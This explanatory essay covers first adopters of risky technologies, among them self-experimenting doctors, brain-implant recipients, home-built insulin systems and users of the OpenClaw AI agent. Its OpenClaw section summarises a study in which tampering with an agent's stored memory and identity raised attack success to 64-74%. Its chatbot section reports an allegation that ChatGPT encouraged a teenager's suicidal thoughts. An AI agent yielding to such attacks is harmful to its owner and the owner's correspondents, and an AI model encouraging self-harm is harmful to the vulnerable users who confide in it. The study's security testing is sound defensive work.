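They preferred experiments where a failure would show up quickly and could be undone. One of the transgender women, for example, arranged two weeks of daily blood tests to compare two forms of oestrogen, found that the expensive one lasted only a little longer in her body, and chose the cheaper one. The three women Van Nostrand interviewed had such similar experiences with hormones that she merged them into one character, but they differed on irreversible surgery. One declined it, one accepted it with reservations, and one would accept it only from surgeons in Thailand.

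This is a sensible rule for someone experimenting alone, who can stop if a dose makes them ill. But it works badly for harms that are rare or slow, and Van Nostrand says her interviewees were largely unconcerned about those. If a drug seriously harms one user in 500, someone who knows 36 users has a 93% chance of knowing nobody it has harmed. If it causes a cancer that takes ten years to appear, none of them would know yet. Grey-market buyers may also be unsure what is in the vial, so a good result with one batch is limited evidence about the next.

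The interviews are better evidence of how such people think than of how well they do. Most of the interviewees came from Van Nostrand's extended social network, which probably overrepresents people who are good at reading research and arranging tests. People who gave up after a bad reaction, or died, would be harder to find. Van Nostrand also reports that she looked for evidence that people who feel in control of their health are healthier, but found that feeling in control did not predict objective outcomes such as hospital visits or cholesterol levels.

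### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface picks up electrical activity in the brain, and software turns it into cursor movements or speech. The first recipients were people with severe paralysis. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, lists the four people in the pilot trial of BrainGate, an American research programme that implanted its first device in 2004. Two had spinal cord injuries, one had had a brainstem stroke, and one had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement.

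Noland Arbaugh, who received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and controlled a computer with a stick held in his mouth. In Vance's *The Merge*, he says his main fear about the surgery was the pain it would cause his mother if it went wrong. He wanted to use a computer more freely and hoped to help other disabled people, but he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, so need was only part of his motive. He had a good deal to lose, because he was young and his injury was not about to kill him.

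The number of people with brain implants of this kind is growing quickly from a very low base. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite a count of 67 people in long-term trials from 1998 to 2023. *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Utrecht researcher Mariska Vansteensel estimated the total at around 150, and it is probably somewhat higher now. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that Neuralink had 21 recipients in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when it announced that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial. Its device remains experimental in the United States. China has approved an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle for people with partial spinal cord injuries. China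 Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes the first patient to receive a commercially approved implant, in Shanghai.

Some recipients have gained a great deal. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, got his implant in July 2023 and can now speak through a computer in a copy of his old voice. The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* reports that almost three years later he was still using it to earn an income and read to his daughter.

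The best safety record comes from BrainGate. Its first 14 participants had their implants for about 33 years combined, and investigators recorded 68 harmful events caused by the device, or about two per person per year. Six were serious. Around half were skin problems, mostly irritation where the connector passes through the scalp. No one had a device-related infection in the brain or deep tissue that needed hospital treatment. This is reassuring, but 14 people are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. Even if each person had a 19% chance of such an infection, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none among 14 people. Among 150 people, a 2% risk per person would give the same one-in-twenty chance.

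Devices can also deteriorate or fail without injuring anyone. Xing and colleagues cite a study that found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips of ten electrode arrays removed from three people after roughly two and a half to six years. In several people with ALS, implants worked at first but later stopped, and researchers don't yet know why.

Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used her implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Then her control of the device became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation. A person in her position may have little to lose on the day of surgery but a great deal to lose once the implant works, and much of that depends on whether someone keeps maintaining the device.

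People who have been through these trials seem well aware of this. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) sets out recommendations that trial participants developed with academic researchers. To make it easier to go first, they want doctors to stop withholding information about trials, and reasonable flexibility about who is eligible. They also want financial protections and plans for care after a trial ends.

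### Turning to a chatbot when care is missing

A chatbot is much easier to try than an implant, and it is available at any hour to people who lack a doctor, a therapist or company. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025), McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and the share was 22% among those aged 18 and over. Nearly 93% of all the users found the advice helpful.

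People who use chatbots for psychological support often cite access and cost as reasons. For *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), Rousmaniere and colleagues surveyed 499 American chatbot users who said they had a mental health condition. Nearly half had used a chatbot for psychological support, and of those, about 90% mentioned accessibility and 70% affordability. For physical health, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, and that about seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This is consistent with people using it when no doctor is available, but many may simply have more free time in the evening.

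Need explains less of the use of AI companions, at least among teenagers. A 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media found that 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried one. The most common reasons were entertainment and curiosity.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that a chatbot can stand in for missing therapy. The researchers gave 106 adults four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, and put 104 others on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, average symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. For someone who cannot get a therapist, a waiting list is about the right comparison. But the people waiting knew they were getting no treatment,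 which may have inflated the difference. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations for signs of danger, a safeguard that most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot lack.

Evidence on medical advice is less encouraging. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what was wrong and what they should do. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some left out important details, and others overlooked the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The models dated from 2024 and today's are much stronger, but it is less clear how far a stronger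 model makes up for a frightened person's incomplete description.

For companionship, the results depend on how researchers measure them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week study of 981 people, those who chose to use a chatbot most were lonelier at the end and spent less time with others. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but loneliness may also have led them to use the chatbot more.

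Serious harms have occurred. In a 2025 case report, doctors described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt, took sodium bromide for three months, and was admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Neither the lawsuit nor this estimate shows whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because neither includes a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot.

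The health hackers' rule is hard to apply here because bad advice can feel as comforting as good advice, whereas a blood test reveals a bad dose of oestrogen. The 93% of young users who found a chatbot helpful may well be right, but they would probably have given much the same answers if some of them were slowly getting worse.

### Better alternatives or earlier access

If people go first because their alternatives are bad, it might be better to improve the alternatives than to make risks easier to take. Van Nostrand's interviews support this objection, since her interviewees said they would have stayed with ordinary medicine if it had worked for them. In her own case, a cheaper approved drug would have been a better remedy than an experimental one from an unofficial seller. The price of tirzepatide later fell considerably.

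The objection is much weaker where nobody knows of a better alternative. More spending on existing treatments would not have given Washkansky a healthy heart in 1967. The objection also doesn't help the person who has to decide now. Someone in distress tonight cannot train more therapists, and AIDS activists in the 1980s could not wait for the normal pace of drug approval. A government can help people now and also work on better alternatives, so the objection matters most when early access makes those alternatives less likely.

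Early access can make a treatment harder to study. BPC-157 is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that Americans buy on the grey market. Undark (2026) asks who will pay for rigorous research on it once that market is thriving. A company has less reason to fund an expensive trial of something people already buy, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Wider access can also add little to research, as with the heart transplants of 1968. Access widened to 64 teams, but a handful of centres that kept operating and studying their patients did most of the work that later made the operation safe.

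The Therabot trial gives some support for offering a chatbot to people who are waiting for a therapist. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so it does not support using a chatbot as a reason to hire fewer therapists. If a health service did that, patients who would otherwise have seen a therapist would have to rely on the chatbot because their alternatives had become worse.

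## People who experiment on themselves

Self-experimenters try a technology early to learn from it, whereas most early users have other aims. Someone might buy a new gadget because it looks useful, or take an unproven drug because they are desperately ill and mainly want to get better. If the technology doesn't work, these users have wasted their effort, but a self-experimenter has still found out what they wanted to know.

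Volunteering for someone else's experiment also differs from self-experimentation. In 1901 John Bullard, an American trying to start a farm in Cuba, let army doctors infect him with yellow fever. *Politics of Participation* (Mehra, 2009) quotes him as calling it "a cold-blooded business proposition". Bullard expected to catch the disease anyway and preferred to have it under good medical care. Some of the project's doctors were self-experimenters, because they had earlier exposed themselves to find out how the disease spread.

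### Doctors who went first

Two physicians wrote the best-known accounts of self-experimentation. Altman's *Who Goes First?* (1987) traces its history from anaesthesia to yellow fever to heart disease, and the cardiologist Allen Weisse published a survey of more than 400 cases in 2012. According to the magazine Proto (2017), nine out of ten experiments in Weisse's survey succeeded, either by supporting the experimenter's hypothesis or by producing other valuable data. Proto also counts a dozen self-experimenters who have won Nobel Prizes. Weisse identified eight scientists who died as a direct result of their experiments, under 2% of his cases (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, *Self-censorship*, 2025).

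Werner Forssmann was a 25-year-old doctor at a small German hospital in 1929. After failing to get permission to experiment on patients, he pushed a rubber tube through a vein in his arm until it reached his heart, and took an X-ray to prove it. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Werner Forßmann*, the experiment attracted little interest and nobody took up the method again for ten years. Forssmann shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1956.

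In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium he suspected of causing stomach ulcers. He thought he was the only person who knew enough to consent to the risk, according to the Lasker Foundation's *gut feeling*. He didn't tell his superiors or his wife, although the bacterium can spread within families. His wife and mother noticed that his breath smelled putrid, and he began vomiting every morning. Ten days after he drank the culture, a sample from his stomach lining was full of the bacteria.

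Marshall had shown that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach. He had not given himself an ulcer, and it took trials in patients to show that killing the bacteria stopped most ulcers from returning. Unwin, Challis and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, cite both men's work to defend small studies. They think such studies can reveal how the body works, even though large trials are still needed to show that a treatment is effective and to detect rare harms.

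A single case can show that something is possible. Forssmann proved that a doctor could put a tube into a living person's heart without killing them, but not how often the procedure would kill. If it had been fatal one time in ten, he would still have had a 90% chance of surviving.

Jesse Lazear's death shows how untidy these experiments could be. He belonged to the US Army board that investigated yellow fever in Cuba in 1900, when few doctors believed that mosquitoes carried the disease. The board's members agreed to test the theory on themselves, partly to avoid criticism for using other people. By mid-August, Lazear had let infected mosquitoes bite five soldiers and then himself, but nobody fell ill. His colleague James Carroll tried next, apparently expecting nothing to happen, and almost died.

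Lazear then exposed Private Dean, possibly after misleading him about the danger, and Dean fell ill too. The remaining board members stopped experimenting on themselves. Mehra thinks Lazear very likely experimented on himself once more, on 13 September. Lazear died of yellow fever that month. Walter Reed, who led the board and never experimented on himself, came back to Cuba and designed a controlled study. He exposed some volunteers to mosquitoes, injected others with patients' blood, and put others in a building full of soiled clothing. Those experiments, rather than Lazear's death, persuaded scientists abroad.

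### Why the record favours successes

Nine out of ten is a very high success rate for any kind of research, but the historians could find that rate even if only half of self-experiments succeeded. Successes would have to be nine times as likely as failures to reach them. Out of 1,000 experiments, for example, they might hear about 450 of the 500 successes and 50 of the 500 failures.

Unsuccessful self-experiments are probably underreported. People retell Marshall's story because he turned out to be right. Someone who swallowed a culture and felt fine might have nothing to publish, and someone who acted without permission would have a reason to keep quiet about a failure. The Scientist's *Testing The Most Curious Subject* adds that an unsuccessful self-experiment can endanger a researcher's reputation and funding.

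A narrower survey found a much higher death rate. *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) collected about 180 cases, mostly of doctors who deliberately exposed themselves to infectious material or tested vaccines on themselves. The 43 cases from before 1874 led to six deaths, or one in seven. The higher rate isn't surprising, because infectious matter is more dangerous than much of what self-experimenters have tried. But six is also close to the total number of deaths that Weisse found across all of medicine. The true rate may be higher still, because Brabin and Brabin assumed that people had recovered unless a source stated otherwise.

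Counting an experiment as a success when it supports the experimenter's hypothesis is also generous, since the hypothesis may be false. In the early nineteenth century, doctors disagreed about whether yellow fever and plague were contagious, and some tried to find out by exposing themselves. Brabin and Brabin list eight such experiments with yellow fever. The outcome is known for only four, and all four doctors stayed well. One of them, Nicolas Chervin, drank large amounts of a patient's black vomit. His report led the French Academy to stop quarantines in 1828. Chervin was right that he could drink the vomit safely, but he could not have learned from this that mosquitoes carried the disease.

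The plague experiments had a worse basis. Of the eight doctors on the list, two died and one fell ill. Antoine Clot, who put pus from a plague patient into a cut in 1835, stayed well and became an influential opponent of the contagion theory. England and Australia abolished their plague quarantines in 1841. If plague matter killed a quarter of the people who tried this, Clot had a three in four chance of surviving, so his survival was weak evidence that it was harmless.

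It can also be hard to say whether an experiment succeeded. Philip Kennedy, an American neurologist, had pioneered brain implants for paralysed people, but regulators withdrew permission to use his device because he could not document that it was safe and sterile. In 2014, aged 67 and healthy, he had a surgeon in Belize implant it in his own brain. His brain swelled, and he woke up unable to speak or move. He recovered and returned for a second operation to fit a transmitter. The wound did not heal, and doctors had to remove the equipment. Proto reports that Kennedy found the recordings encouraging. Critics pointed out that no one else was using his electrodes, so no one could check his results.

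### A virologist treats her own cancer

Beata Halassy, a virologist in Zagreb, was both a need-driven adopter and a self-experimenter. In 2020 she learned that her breast cancer had come back for the second time. Some viruses infect and destroy tumour cells, and researchers were already testing them against breast cancer. She told her oncologists that she would inject the tumour with viruses from her own laboratory before trying any other treatment. They agreed to monitor her and to intervene if she had a bad reaction or the tumour progressed.

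*An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024), which Halassy co-wrote, describes her treatment. She received seven injections of a measles vaccine strain over three weeks, then three of an animal virus that causes at worst flu-like symptoms in people. By day 8 the tumour had swollen from 2.47 cubic centimetres to 4.28, which might have led a less knowledgeable patient to stop, but trials in liver cancer had already found temporary swelling of this kind. After two months the tumour had shrunk to 0.91 cubic centimetres and no longer invaded the skin or muscle, and surgeons removed it. She then took the cancer drug trastuzumab for a year. She was still free of cancer 45 months after surgery, whereas the earlier recurrences had come at intervals of about 22 months.

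The shrinkage is fairly good evidence that the injections did something, because she had no other treatment during those two months. The measurements are not perfectly comparable, since the first came from scans and the last from the removed tumour. The long remission is much weaker evidence, because surgery and trastuzumab may explain much of it. Halassy had expected the tumour to be triple-negative again, a type with few effective treatments, but the biopsy showed that it had become HER2-positive, the type that trastuzumab targets. She had started the injections before she knew this, so her conventional options were better than she had thought.

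Halassy had trouble publishing the work because of concerns about the ethics of self-experimentation. One worry was that other patients might copy her and put off standard treatment. Live viruses can also spread to people nearby, although these two had good safety records. No ethics committee had approved the experiment in advance, and her institution's review board said self-experimentation did not need its approval.

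Review boards disagree about self-experimentation. Proto describes a Boston official who routinely turned down researchers' proposals to study themselves, and a Texas board that decided a neuroscientist's plan to scan his own brain twice a week fell outside its rules. Pugh and colleagues think it is a mistake either to reject every self-experiment or to exempt them all. They separate the question of whether someone may experiment on themselves from whether a journal should publish the experiment. A liberal society may have little justification for stopping a competent adult from taking a private risk, but publication can affect other people's choices.

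They therefore think journals should ask whether the person understood what they were doing, whether the risk was reasonable, and whether anyone else was in danger. They think Halassy's case does well on all three. Their main reservation about her precautions is that she used research-grade viruses, when purer, clinical-grade preparations might have been safer, and the case report does not explain her choice.

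The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the physicians are also subjects. Pugh and colleagues cite the legal scholar George Annas, who rejects this exception. He thinks the drafters included it because American researchers, including Reed, had run dangerous experiments of their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas, by contrast, thought researchers should be the first to volunteer.

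Pugh and colleagues make a good case for publishing Halassy's report. Suppressing it would have hidden a potentially useful result, and the report warns patients not to treat self-medication as a first resort. But a journal that judges cases one at a time will tend to see the successes. If the tumour had kept growing, Halassy's doctors would have switched to conventional treatment, and there might have been no paper. Journals could reduce this problem by asking self-experimenters to register their plans before they start and by publishing failures too.

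### An artificial pancreas in small steps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the body over time, and too much can make a person unconscious or kill them within hours. In 2013 Dana Lewis, an American with the disease, worried that she would sleep through the alarm on her glucose monitor. After a programmer found a way to extract the monitor's data, she and her partner, Scott Leibrand, used the method to build a louder alarm.

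They then added a program that predicted Lewis's glucose level and suggested what to do. She still decided on every dose, so she could compare the program's advice with her own judgement and with how her glucose then changed. In December 2014, after about a year of this, they let the program adjust her insulin pump automatically. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS so other people could build their own.

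The design limited the harm a mistake could do. The program could raise or lower the steady flow of insulin only within set limits, and each change expired after about half an hour. If the computer crashed or lost contact with the monitor, the pump went back to its normal settings. Each change was small enough to reverse, and the monitor measured Lewis's glucose, the outcome that mattered, every five minutes, so a bad decision would usually show up while there was still time to correct it.

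*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another home-made system. Over six months, the share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%, a gain of nearly an hour and a half a day. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the study had no control group and people willing to assemble their own system may be unusually careful about their diabetes. The youngest user was one year old, so in that case a parent was experimenting on a child.

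A randomised trial in New Zealand dealt with most of these doubts. As the *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes, it ran for 24 weeks at four sites and compared an open-source system with a pump and glucose sensor that did not adjust doses automatically. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published the results in 2022:

| Group | People | Time in target range at the start | Time in target range at the end |
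|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source automatic dosing | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, automatic dosing added 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours 20 minutes a day. The participants knew which system they had, but that matters less for a sensor reading than for a mood score. Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. But the 44 people on automatic dosing had used it for only about 20 years combined. Even if each person had a severe event every seven years on average, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in that time.

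A smaller trial of another open-source system also raised no safety concerns. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, note that its 20 participants did about as well as people using commercial systems. They hope such trials will make doctors less hesitant. A control group was needed to measure how much an open-source system would help people who had not built one, because Lewis's experience could show only that it worked for her.

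### Tests that overturned an impression

Most self-experimenters have no measurement as clear as a glucose reading. Gwern Branwen, a writer who spent years testing supplements and habits on himself, thinks people who do this without proper controls fool themselves in predictable ways. He gives several examples from his own experience in *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (van Nostrand and Branwen, 2026).

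One was low-level laser therapy, which means shining a weak laser or lamp on the body. A year of his records showed a strong association between using it and having good days. He then tossed a coin each day to decide whether to use it, and the effect fell to zero. He attributes the earlier association to having used the laser more often on days that were already going well. Suppose half of someone's days are good, and they use a useless device on 70% of good days and 30% of bad ones. Then 70% of the days with the device will be good, compared with 30% of the days without it. A coin toss breaks this link because the result doesn't depend on how the day is going.

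Branwen always knew whether he had used a laser, but he could take a pill without knowing whether it contained the drug. A common method is to fill identical capsules with the drug or an inactive powder, take one at random, and find out which it was only after recording the results. Although he knew about the placebo effect, he sometimes felt sure that a substance was working and then learned that he had taken the placebo. He also ran a blinded test of LSD microdosing (taking doses too small to cause a trip) and found no benefit.

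Other tests found that taking vitamin D in the evening made his sleep worse than taking it in the morning, and that reddening his computer screen at night improved his sleep. He still acts on both results.

Blinded experiments can still be slow and measure the wrong thing. A daily test of something that wears off quickly might take a month or two, but Branwen estimates that a treatment with a three-day delay could need six months. He also lost faith in what he was measuring. On his most productive days he often skipped the gym and went to bed late, so his records made them look like bad days. He eventually stopped running experiments. No sensor measures whether life is going better, whereas Lewis could measure glucose, and keeping it in range is much of the purpose of diabetes treatment.

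### The first users of OpenClaw

In the last week of January 2026, thousands of people installed OpenClaw, a free AI agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer and can connect to their email, calendar, files and smart-home devices. Many of the first users were technically skilled and curious about what an agent could do with that much access, so they resembled self-experimenters in some ways.

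*OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that the number of OpenClaw installations that Censys, a security company, could see on the public internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. By default, the agent accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access. These users, or whoever set up their systems, had put the control page on the open internet anyway.

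Most of the exposed installations still required a secret token before a visitor could see or control anything, so the count is a better measure of how many were visible online than of how many were unsecured. It also doesn't show whether anyone broke in. Because it leaves out people who kept their installations private, it can't show what share of users were careless.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested 12 attack scenarios on a working copy of OpenClaw with four AI models. On average, 24.6% of attacks succeeded against the unaltered agent. OpenClaw keeps lasting records of its capabilities, its identity and what it knows, and tampering with any one of these raised the average to between 64% and 74%. Even the most resistant model became more than three times as vulnerable.

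With the best of three defences, attacks that targeted the agent's capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Locking the agent's files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also prevented legitimate updates, which an assistant needs to learn its owner's preferences. Researchers chose and carried out these attacks, so the figures do not measure how likely an ordinary user was to come to harm. Newer models may resist attacks better, although the researchers attribute the weakness to the agent's design rather than to any one model.

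OpenClaw was a worse subject for a self-experiment than Lewis's insulin system. Lewis gave her program a little control at a time, while OpenClaw had full access to the user's computer. She could see a mistake on her monitor within minutes, but someone whose private messages had been copied might not find out for months, if ever. A user could quickly learn whether the agent was good at booking restaurants and still know almost nothing about whether it was safe.

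Users also put other people at risk. An inbox is mostly other people's messages, and an agent that can send email can deceive the people who trust its owner. If each of the 21,639 visible installations had access to messages from 100 different people, over two million correspondents would be exposed. Employees who connected a work account put their employer's data and customers at risk. Some users also let their agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched on 27 January, where they exchanged messages with strangers' agents.

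Anyone who sends an email trusts the recipient not to install bad software or leave a laptop on a train, but accepting that ordinary risk does not mean agreeing to let an experimental program read the message and act on it. An employer can set rules about which tools its staff may use, and AI laboratories that test their own models before release can do the same. A friend who once sent a user medical news had no such control and probably never knew about the agent.

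Installing OpenClaw was therefore self-experimentation only for people who kept the risk largely to themselves, for example by running it on a spare computer with new accounts and no real correspondence. Someone who connected their main inbox also exposed other people, much as Maitland's inoculation of Mary Batt put the servants at risk without their knowledge. The safer setup makes the agent less useful, because much of its value comes from access to the user's real messages and files. But a user could start that way and grant more access gradually, just as Lewis spent a year checking her program's advice before she let it control the pump.

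## People exposed first without choosing it

Bystanders, such as the people whose messages were in OpenClaw users' inboxes, often don't know that a new technology has put them at risk, so protecting them has to start with telling them. Conscripted subjects usually know that something is happening to them but have no way to refuse or appeal.

### Enslaved women, prisoners and paid volunteers

Between 1845 and 1849 the surgeon J. Marion Sims operated on a group of enslaved women in Montgomery, Alabama. Each had a vesicovaginal fistula, a hole between the bladder and the vagina that can form during a long obstructed labour and leaves a woman constantly leaking urine. No surgeon could reliably repair one. Sims named three of the women, Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy, in his autobiography. He gave them no anaesthetic, and Lucy nearly died of an infection after her first operation. Anarcha went through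 about thirty operations before Sims closed her fistula with silver wire in 1849.

Sims wrote that he operated only with the women's consent, but no account by any of them survives. *The medical ethics of Dr J Marion Sims* (Wall, 2006) defends him by arguing that the women had every reason to want a cure and that surgeons had barely begun to use ether. Deirdre Cooper Owens's *Medical Bondage* (2017) emphasizes slavery itself more. Owners wanted women who could work and bear children, and Sims had his patients work as nurses between operations.

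Both accounts could be right. Anarcha may have badly wanted the first operation and still had no way to refuse the twentieth. If she can be called an adopter at all, she was one driven by need, and she was also a conscripted subject. Sims later opened a women's hospital in New York and became president of the American Medical Association.

American drug companies later relied on prisoners. In 1972, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials roughly estimated that more than 90% of experimental drugs had their first human tests in prisons, according to the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Prisons suited the companies because the subjects stayed in one place, ate the same food and accepted low pay.

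The practice ended mainly because people doubted that prisoners could freely consent. In *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, Kipnis describes the worry that a prisoner's agreement may simply reflect the wishes of those in authority. Small payments, cleaner quarters and hopes of parole also mean much more to someone in prison. Journalists and Congress exposed abuses in the early 1970s, a national commission recommended strict limits in 1976, and the federal prison system stopped the trials that year. In 1978, federal rules restricted government-funded research on prisoners.

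When the FDA tried to extend similar restrictions to drug company trials in 1980, inmates at the state prison in Jackson, Michigan, sued to keep taking part. The FDA put its rule on hold, but by then most companies had left the prisons. Kipnis mentions that prisoners with HIV later complained that they could not join early trials of the only drugs that offered them any hope. A healthy prisoner testing a blood pressure drug, by contrast, had no medical reason to take it. Keeping people out of research protects them from its risks but also denies them its benefits, and which matters more depends on how good their alternatives are.

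Companies now pay healthy volunteers to do much of this work. Hurley, a health economist, reports that volunteers received £2,000 each in a 2006 London trial in which six men became critically ill. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, the pay was €1,900; one man died and five others suffered brain damage. She describes the usual participants as students and people with little or no work. One large American test site closed after reports that its owner was paying undocumented immigrants to take part in trials under ethically dubious conditions.

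Disasters on this scale are rare. For *Adverse Events* (2020), the sociologist Jill Fisher followed 178 American volunteers for three years and found that many saw the trials as a fairly safe way to earn money. Most of the volunteers were men, and most were Black or Hispanic. A typical trial paid about $3,000, but few people could live on trials alone, because they had to pass screening each time and wait between trials for the last drug to leave their bodies. Some skipped the wait or kept quiet about symptoms to avoid losing a place. This puts volunteers at risk and can make a drug look safer than it is.

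These volunteers are hard to classify. They can walk out, which a prisoner or an enslaved woman could not, but many sign up because they have no better way to earn the money. They are closest to need-driven adopters, except that they need money rather than treatment. Unlike most patients in a cancer trial, they cannot get healthier from the drug even if it works, so the fee is all they personally stand to gain.

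### Accusing benefit claimants by computer

Two government computer systems of the 2010s show how automated decisions can expose far more people to a technology without their choosing it. Both systems mostly compared records and applied fixed rules, and neither was a modern AI model. Much of the damage came from one flawed calculation.

Suppose an Australian student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office has only the annual total, which averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The student therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging would be harmless for someone with a steady wage, but people who claim benefits for part of a year rarely have one.

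Australia's Robodebt scheme used this method from 2015 to 2019 to demand repayments, and left claimants to disprove the debts, often with payslips several years old. At its peak, the scheme handled about 20,000 discrepancies a week, as many as staff had followed up in a year before automation. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

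The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. By then, a royal commission had called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from families who linked it to suicides. Some people the scheme pursued may have owed money, but averaging could not show who did or how much they owed.

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. It too spread earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter, and it also searched for other mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. It then sent an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer checked, and treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings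 up to August 2015:

| How MiDAS cases were decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million more to settle a lawsuit. Staff involvement seems to have helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still dreadful for accusations of fraud, and staff who start from a computer's fraud flag may not look hard for an innocent explanation.

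Newer systems do use modern AI. The British Home Office tested a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise interviews with asylum seekers for the officials deciding their claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial.

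An official still makes the decision, which is a safeguard if they read the transcript, but reading it uses up some of the time saved. An asylum seeker cannot sensibly refuse the interview and may never see the summary, so they are badly placed to catch a mistake.

Benefits offices can also use AI for much lower-risk tasks. Services Australia, which runs Australia's welfare payments, lists its uses of AI in *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. They include checking whether an uploaded document has missing pages or needs rotating. Claimants may have no more choice about this than about Robodebt, but a wrongly rotated page is easier to correct than a false debt.

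### Do oppressive technologies start with the powerless?

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks these cases belong to a general pattern, which he describes in *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model*, a post on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that institutions first impose oppressive technologies on prisoners, migrants, children, mental patients and benefit recipients, which makes the tools seem normal and removes their faults. The tools then move up the "privilege gradient" until they reach almost everyone. Institutions start with these groups, he writes elsewhere on the blog, because rich and powerful people get results when they complain. One of his examples is eating dinner in front of a security camera, once a feature of high-security prisons and now something people pay to have at home.

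The claim is hard to test because some definitions of "oppressive" make it true automatically. If a technology counts as oppressive only when people cannot refuse it, then the first people exposed to it must be people who cannot refuse. A fairer test is to look at technologies that watch, score or penalise someone on another party's behalf, and ask who was subjected to them first.

Some technologies were used first on people who had not chosen them, then spread more widely. British officials in nineteenth-century Bengal took fingerprints from contractors, pensioners and prisoners. Police forces later took them from suspects, and travellers now give them at many borders. Employers tracked the pace of warehouse and call-centre workers for years before similar software spread to office staff during the pandemic.

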